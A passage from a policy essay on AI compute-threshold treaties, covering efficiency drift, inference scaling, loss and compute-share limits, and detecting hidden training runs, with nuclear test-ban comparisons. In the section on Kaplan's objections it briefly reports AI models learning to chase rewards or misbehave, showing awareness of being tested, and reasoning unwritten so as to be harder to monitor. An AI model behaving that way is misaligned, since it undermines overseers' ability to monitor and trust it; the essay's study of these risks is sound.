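A treaty drafter needs the lower number. Davidson guesses that the two are usually close, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and he wants them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a fixed cap would eventually stop capability from rising. I would be surprised if a cap worked that well, partly because it would change what researchers look for. Developers had good reason to favour methods that suited the next, larger run while budgets were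 growing several-fold a year, but under a lasting limit they would look for methods that work best at the permitted size.

### A 10²⁶ cap after two years

Suppose a treaty sets its cap at 10²⁶ FLOP because of what a run of that size can produce on the day of signature. To keep the prohibited capability the same, the number has to fall as efficiency rises:

cap after t years = original cap ÷ (annual efficiency gain)^t

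At threefold a year, the cap after two years is 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At sixfold a year, it is 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates.

| Estimate | Basis | Annual efficiency gain | 10²⁶ cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to the scale of 2023 | about 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
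| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | about 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess after reviewing the estimates | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 10²⁴ |
| Scher | Forecast of catch-up, based on 2023–2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.5 × 10²³ |

A nuclear test cap meant to hold silo-destroying power constant would have had to fall from 150 kilotons to about 80 in two years, given the average rate at which missile accuracy improved. That would have been awkward to negotiate, and the AI cap has to fall by much more.

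The drift also makes the differences between the proposals matter less over time. The highest proposed prohibition threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cover that gap in just under four years, and gains of threefold a year would cover it in a little over six. A government that wins a hard argument for 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁷ therefore gains a few years, unless the threshold is later lowered.

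A lower cap also covers smaller runs, which are harder to find because they need less equipment. Over 90 days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, while one of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 900. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controlling AI through computation would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

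A fixed cap could still slow progress. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models had been improving by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 points a year. A cap that froze the size of the largest training runs would therefore remove a little under half of annual progress, and a gain of that size would take about two years instead of one. The true figure for better methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the slowdown might be large or hardly noticeable.

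### Spending more on each answer

A developer can also use more computation when running a model, without enlarging the training run, which is called inference scaling. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Another method is to have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Like better missile accuracy, inference scaling makes the product of a permitted event more powerful afterwards.

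In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers what greater use of inference might mean for compute thresholds. Epoch AI had found that ten times more inference could improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. These gains could compound. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference performs like one trained with 10²⁷. If that worked, a training run at MIRI's proposed limit could match the results of one a thousand times larger.

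Few people could afford to use 10,000 times more inference on every question. An answer that normally costs one cent to produce would then cost $100. That price would ruin a chatbot business but would hardly deter someone who needed a single answer for a weapon. Ord therefore expects the early danger to come from a small number of important tasks, where users could scale up inference enormously.

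He also argues that performance often stops improving as inference increases, and that models with more training can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. He had earlier argued that inference scaling could "derail" governance by training thresholds, but by October 2025 he was saying that it complicates those thresholds and that regulators need not abandon them.

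In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, tested the argument against public benchmark results. He grouped models by training compute and counted how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each group needed to reach the same score. He concluded that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 10^1.4, or 25, times more inference. At that rate, cutting training compute from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 16,000 times more inference, which is close to Ord's illustration.

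The 10^1.4 figure deserves some caution because it comes from one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, only about 14 times (10^1.16) as many. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. A model trained with less compute is often smaller and performs fewer operations per token, so the increase in inference computation needed to offset a tenfold cut in training compute may be even smaller.

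His stronger evidence is that the exchange has a limit. On all four benchmarks he examined, each additional token helped less than the last, and eventually more tokens stopped helping. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. This held for models from every period he looked at, although newer models could generally use more tokens before levelling off. Ord's example requires the exchange to continue through three factors of ten, but a 10²⁴ model may well plateau before then.

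The benefit of extra inference also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models in 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times more compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. This is mildly reassuring for a compute cap because the dangerous tasks are presumably among the hard ones, but two models from one company are weak evidence.

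The plateaus may not last. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) finds that some models benefit from extra inference only up to the most they used on any one training task, while others, including some current models, keep improving far beyond it. Tillman expects developers to push the limit further, for instance by having many copies work on a problem together. Ruiloba Portilla's data comes from single benchmark runs, not repeated attempts, so it may understate what a determined user could achieve. Inference is also getting cheaper. According to an estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of achieving a given GPQA score with open models falls about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

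### Training on what inference produces

Ord's other concern is that developers will feed the results of inference back into training. A developer lets a model think for a long time about each problem, collects its best answers, and trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the long thinking. The new model can then produce even better answers when it thinks for a long time, and the developer repeats the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

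Training a system on the results of its own search has worked very well in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. It chose each move by searching through possible moves thousands of times, then trained on those choices. Within 72 hours it was winning by 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Even with the search switched off, the final system played at a professional level. Language models are harder because most questions have no final score, and Ord noted in 2025 that nobody had yet made the full process work for them. It might succeed in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and stall elsewhere.

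Ruiloba Portilla finds this concern harder to dismiss than the one about inference after release. He cannot see the process in public data, but the conditions for it are in place. Developers are training smaller models on more data than they would under the usual formulas, which makes inference cheaper. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used set of benchmarks has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, though the figure varies widely with the score. Cheap inference makes it affordable to generate large amounts of good training data.

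A laboratory can get around a cap on training runs by using inference to generate training data, unless the cap counts that inference too. Suppose it uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to have a model write and check solutions, then 9 × 10²³ to train a new model on the best of them. The run complies with a 10²⁴ cap if only the training counts, but the total is almost ten times the cap if the inference is included. Ord reads the EU's AI Act as counting inference that contributes to training. A treaty would need to do the same explicitly and say how far back the count goes, because the model that wrote the solutions may itself have come from a run above the cap before the treaty existed.

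## Revising a threshold or replacing it with another measure

Training keeps getting more efficient, so correcting a compute threshold once is not enough. An agreement can lower the threshold over time, restrict the research that makes it obsolete, or limit something other than FLOP. All three options depend on information from inside the other country. The 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests depended on such information much less, because seismologists abroad could check compliance at least roughly.

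### Lowering the number over time

The START treaty of 1991 shows how to write a falling limit into an agreement. Its text, which legislators could read before they voted, allowed each side 9,150 warheads three years after the treaty took effect, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. Both sides met the final limit in 2001.

An AI treaty could include a similar schedule, but its drafters would have to guess the rate of efficiency gains in advance. Suppose they assume sixfold a year, so that a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, the largest permitted run will then match what took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty was signed, and the cap will have loosened despite the cuts. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, that run will match just 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the original allowance. Developers could then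 fairly complain that the treaty had become much stricter than the one they accepted.

A technical body could respond to events as they happen, but nuclear treaties gave such bodies little power. New START had a commission of American and Russian officials that could adjust procedures, but any change to substantive obligations needed a formal amendment, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Amending a treaty with many members is harder still. An amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty needs approval from a majority of all parties, including each of the three original ones. When a conference in 1991 considered extending the ban to underground tests, American opposition was enough to block the change.

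Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose thresholds could change after it took effect. To keep the number of decision-makers small, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could revise thresholds faster than an amendment conference could, but the US Senate would have to consent in advance to thresholds it had not seen, set by a council on which China held one of the two seats.

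The nearest working precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty that protects the ozone layer. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every party without fresh ratification, and governments have used the procedure several times. They could argue from shared data because scientists anywhere can measure the chemicals in the air. AI companies, however, keep much of the evidence about algorithmic efficiency in private records. A body that set the cap from public data would have to rely on estimates of yearly improvement that range from none to fiftyfold. A company that supplied better data would show its rivals how good its methods were.

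A falling cap is also harder to ratify than a fixed one. Each reduction could prohibit runs for which some company has already built a data centre, and the side with better methods would gain from every cut because it could do more with the compute still allowed. The schedule also has no natural end. START stopped at 6,000 warheads, but a cap that falls sixfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP reaches 10²² in about five years. A handful of H100s can complete a run of that size in 90 days, so by then the cap would probably be below the detection floor, the smallest run that monitoring reliably finds.

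American state law shows how soon pressure to revise a threshold can begin. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers must follow their safety rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has urged a reduction to 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. At sixfold gains a year, that reduction would offset about fifteen months of progress. The article also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

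### Restricting the research that raises efficiency

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also address the cause of the drift by restricting research that contributes to frontier AI development. It would also restrict research that could undermine the agreement's verification methods. The restrictions would cover certain machine learning work and could later extend to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and note that governments have experience restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research.

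Such restrictions could help even if they worked imperfectly. If they reduced efficiency gains from sixfold to threefold a year, a fixed cap would weaken by a factor of 9 over two years instead of 36. A scheduled cap could then fall more slowly, which would make it easier to ratify.

Observing research is much harder than counting chips. A few companies make AI chips, and a large collection of them needs a building and a power supply. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper and test it on very little hardware. The proposed agreement allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s complete a run of that size in about 18 days, so one small laboratory could carry out twenty such experiments a year without required inspections. The main limit on this research is that some methods show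 their full value only in large runs, which the cap would prevent.

History suggests that a government can hide a research programme for a long time. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments grasped its scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In the nuclear case, the best-known outside clue was that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed this in 1942 and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Under an agreed ban on AI research, a lack of publications would not indicate a secret programme, because scientists who complied would stop publishing too.

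A rival state would therefore depend on interviews, informants and access to laboratories. Informants may become scarcer as AI systems do more of the research. The systems' work leaves computer logs, but the developer keeps those.

### Pretraining loss as the thing to limit

Another way to deal with the drift is to limit a measured result. During pre-training, a model repeatedly assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before:

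loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% every time has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22. Perplexity is e^loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Log-perplexity is another name for loss.

Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or finds better data or methods. Better pre-training would therefore bring a developer to a loss limit sooner, whereas it lets the developer get more from a run that stays below a compute threshold. A loss limit is also useful because a developer can measure loss during a run and stop, though the partly trained weights already exist by then.

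On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

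Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although he worried that they would show competitors where the company stood. On a fixed sample of code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, a range OpenAI may reach soon. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, and Cotra and Denain's trend for the 2026 models falls by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, the company would reach 0.70 in two to three months and 0.68 in about four. Governments would probably need longer than that to agree on the test text.

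Comparing loss across companies is difficult because each company splits text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses, so its loss per token can be higher even if it predicts the text equally well. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. This problem looks solvable, because an auditor can use the same text for every company and divide the total loss by the number of characters in the text.

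### Kaplan's objections and his alternative

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published his company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

Loss has the drawback that it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds after pre-training. The table shows the OpenAI figures that 机器之心 reproduced from Kaplan's post. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

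| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's own measure, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most, which is what a treaty has to limit.

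Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicted capability from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. A loss limit would slow progress by about half at most, and perhaps by only a quarter. The upper figure is close to the effect of freezing the size of training runs, which Ho and colleagues estimate would remove a little under half of annual progress. Ivanov cautions that his result may not carry over to the leading closed models, especially if a limit led a company to put all its effort into post-training.

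A drafter could cover part of this gap with a second limit, such as the separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training that Scher and colleagues propose. But that brings back a compute threshold, which would become less effective as reinforcement learning became more efficient.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the training settings wind down at the end of a run, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable.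 Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Sometimes it may be unclear whether a company is cheating, for instance if it switches to training models to predict several tokens at once.

Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. If a limit stopped companies from improving pre-training, they would probably apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, four recent models misbehaved less as the pretrained model grew stronger, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only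 four models from one company, and Kaplan notes that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the evidence for that but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and a company would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

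Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to game because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it. This is a good argument for companies with customers, but it is much weaker for a treaty, because a government laboratory with a secret model has no sales to lose and could show inspectors a weakened copy. As with any limit on capabilities, a model can be tested only after its weights exist.

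### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argue that under a limit on loss, companies would still have reason to look for better pre-training methods, even if they could not use them yet. Those methods could leak or be stolen. If the limit ended or a company broke it, the company could apply all its unused methods at once and return to something close to the old trend. Compute thresholds have the same problem. Similarly, under New START the United States kept warheads in storage that it could have put back on missiles. The parallel is only rough, because officials know how many warheads are in storage, while nobody outside a company can say how many unused methods it has.

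They still support a loss limit. A temporary delay is harmful overall only if the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time did good, and governments might relax the limit gradually or not at all. They would prefer to combine the limit with restrictions on pre-training research, but research is difficult to observe. They also want a third party to judge compliance, since Pachocki doesn't name one.

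For a rival state, the obstacle is access to the model. Ivanov could measure loss himself because the developers had published their weights. With a closed model, an inspector would have to bring text to the developer's computers and run it through the pretrained model there. The inspector would then need some assurance that this was the model the developer actually used, not an older one kept for inspections, and no signal outside the building would help provide it.

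### Limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting how a company divides its computing time. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which hardware and with what data. It would convert the total to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that do not. The first group includes experiments, generating training data, training, and any internal inference that supports them.

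In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities. This includes two percentage points used to serve customers in cases where the company later trains on the results. By counting that compute, the proposal closes the loophole that generated data opens in a cap on individual training runs. Under a limit, the capabilities share might fall to 20%, while the share that only serves customers might rise from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress once AI systems do the research themselves. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

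The companion website, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests a public report every two weeks, which an independent auditor would verify. The report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry legal penalties, for example by including the figures in a company's financial disclosures. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a real slowdown and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the limit. They worry most that companies will use chips outside the company or label capabilities work as something else, and they admit they cannot define capabilities work precisely.

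A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities also permits more compute as the total grows. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces the compute available for capabilities by a factor of 4.4, but a company that doubles its chips every year regains the original amount in a little over two years. The limit would therefore need to be combined with a ceiling on chips. It would also suit some countries better than others, because an American company can use its spare compute to serve paying customers, whereas a state laboratory without customers would have to leave much of its hardware idle.

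To check a share, a rival would need to know the other side's total number of chips and what each job was for, and the developer writes the job logs. Voluntary arrangements are moving towards this kind of access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives figures on how it allocates compute and promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

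An early example suggests that such access falls far short of what a treaty would require. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A Chinese inspector would be asking for the same information for a country with its own developers. The two governments could agree to accept an auditor's findings without seeing the evidence, whereas in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union could at least check each other's tests with their own seismometers.

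## Finding an undeclared training run from outside

Besides seismic waves and fallout, a nuclear test produces other signals that distant instruments can detect. A test in the open air produces infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, and a test under water produces sound that can cross an ocean. Even a test deep underground can leak radioactive gas.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors all of these signals through the network that the 1996 treaty set up. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* lists 170 seismic stations, 60 infrasound stations, 11 underwater stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, and 16 laboratories for the finished network. Eighty-nine countries host these facilities, so no single government controls most of the evidence. In February, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). The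 organisation certified an infrasound station in Antarctica in October, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

The network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to an earlier statement by the CTBTO (2026). The 150-kiloton cap of 1974 was 300 times higher, so a government today could be confident of noticing any test near that cap, even if it argued about the exact size.

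### The disputed event of June 2020

The margin disappears when the treaty bans explosions of every size, as the 1996 treaty does. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, delivered to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, DiNanno (2026) accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had hidden its activities by "decoupling", or muffling an explosion to weaken its seismic waves. The CTBTO answered the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time.

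Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details at an event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said that a station in Kazakhstan had picked up a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT, close to China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected activity, but it described two very small events, 12 seconds apart and at estimated locations nearly 60 kilometres from each other. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation said it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

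Yeaw's own estimate of the size was about 10 tons, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. That is about a fiftieth of the detection floor. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, thought the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, and he could neither confirm nor deny a test, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Dando estimated that an unmuffled explosion would have been perhaps tens of tons, and said a muffled one could have been as large as a kilotonne. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an ambassador's denial, which relied on the CTBTO's first statement. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive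 for or against the allegation.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov compared three days of the network's recordings with the waveforms of earlier events in the region, a technique that can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. He found 30 probable events where the official bulletin had listed one. Most fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry, and an analyst would still have to review each of them. The technique can therefore find many events below the usual threshold, but it is hard to tell a small test from a quarry blast.

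The negotiators of the 1996 treaty expected this. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the same conference that the network "was never meant to stand alone" (Floyd, 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections to deal with smaller explosions, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force.

### What a data centre gives off

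A large AI data centre is hard to miss. It takes years to plan and build, and it needs a high-capacity grid connection. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 megawatts (MW) to 10 gigawatts, with 2-gigawatt sites already partly in operation. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site needs a large cooling plant, which satellites can photograph.

A satellite can show where a large training run could take place, but not whether one did. Power lines and cooling towers look the same the week before a prohibited run as they do during it, and much the same if the chips spend the whole year answering customers' questions. In a nuclear test, by contrast, the explosion itself produces the seismic wave, so the wave shows that an explosion happened and when, to within seconds.

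This is less of a handicap if the treaty requires parties to register every large data centre, because an undeclared building full of AI chips would then be a violation whatever the chips were doing. The monitor would also have more time than with a nuclear explosion, which is over in an instant and may leave only a weak recording. Analysts can photograph a building again next month. Neither advantage helps if the prohibited run takes place in a declared data centre, where pictures of the outside are of almost no use.

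### Reading the rhythm of a training run

When training starts, one outward sign changes, which is the pattern of power use. The chips in a large run compute in near lockstep, then pause to exchange results, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Inference has no such shared cycle, because a server handles a changing mix of requests.

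Power companies have already recorded this rhythm by accident. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid disturbance reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year-long record from Dominion Energy, an American utility, that contains an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles a second. People first took it for a grid stability fault, but it came from training. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) uses Dominion's measurements of an AI training load to show how the pattern changed over two months.

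A monitor could look for the rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In tests on simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. Its performance on a real data centre is unknown. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also set it off.

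Swings in power demand might reveal a training run as seismic waves reveal a nuclear test, but they can't be measured from as far away. Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter at the data centre, outside the operator's control, and Dominion took its measurements on its own network. Seismic waves pass through the planet, but swings in power demand travel only along wires, and no power line connects the American and Chinese grids. To detect a run in the other country this way, a government would need that country's utility data or a meter on its soil, so it would face the problem of access again.

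The signal may also fade for reasons unrelated to cheating. Sudden swings of tens of megawatts in power demand threaten grid stability, and regulators or utilities have refused some new data centres because of them. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that spreads each swing over thirty seconds or more. A data centre that installed such equipment to protect the grid would also make its activity harder to detect from the grid, and an inspector could hardly blame it for that.

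### The smallest data centre that outsiders can find

If outsiders can find only the facility, it matters how small a facility they can find. Koopmanschap and Barten address this most directly in the open literature. They estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and is still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that detection becomes much harder below that size.

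Their reasoning rests largely on cooling. A 10 MW data centre would typically use an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, but its computing equipment fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with that much cooling stands out. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, and a 100 kW site fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The table gives their comparison, with the last column added here from the formula at 40% utilisation.

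| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks like this | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of mid-size commercial buildings | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |

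Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for analysts to check one by one. Above 0.1 MW the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and that excludes other businesses with a similarly steady load.

Other methods add little at long range. A training run's heavy data traffic stays on the internal network, so anyone intercepting communications outside cannot see it. Sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, which might help with an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby. Seismology can detect nuclear tests from other continents, but it can at best confirm a suspicion about a data centre.

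The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is less certain than its frequent use suggests, because it comes from a single open study. Joshua Clymer built a program to pick out data centres in satellite images, and it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The smallest site this method can detect could therefore be about a third of the size usually quoted. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

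They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI searched public records and satellite images and located facilities holding about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites and most of their owners were not hiding them.

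The conversion from power to chips is also uncertain. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates about 1.6 kW per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, so a 10 MW site holds only about 6,200 of them. With the most efficient newer chips he considers, the same site could hold the equivalent of about 10,700 H100s. Even if satellites and analysts can still detect sites down to the same power level, each generation of hardware therefore allows more computation to go undetected.

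### How long a prohibited run stays visible

If the floor for satellite detection is 10,000 H100-equivalents, satellites would probably reveal an undeclared site built for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly three times the floor. They would not help with a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs only about 320. Of the four proposed prohibition thresholds, only the two at 10²⁷ FLOP require a site above the floor.

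As algorithmic efficiency rises, the time until the capability of today's 10²⁶ run fits under the floor is:

years until undetectable = ln(32,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln(annual efficiency gain)

This gives about eight months at sixfold growth a year and about thirteen months at threefold. Both are shorter than most arms control negotiations. A party could be confident when it signed a treaty that it would detect any site able to produce a given capability, and lose that confidence before the other side's parliament voted on the treaty.

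To keep up with sixfold annual gains, monitors would have to find sites of 1.7 MW after one year and 0.28 MW after two. At 0.28 MW, a site's cooling equipment would look much like that of any mid-size business. Monitoring nuclear tests has been easier because methods such as Kitov's lower the seismic detection threshold over time, while an explosion of a given yield still shakes the ground just as hard.

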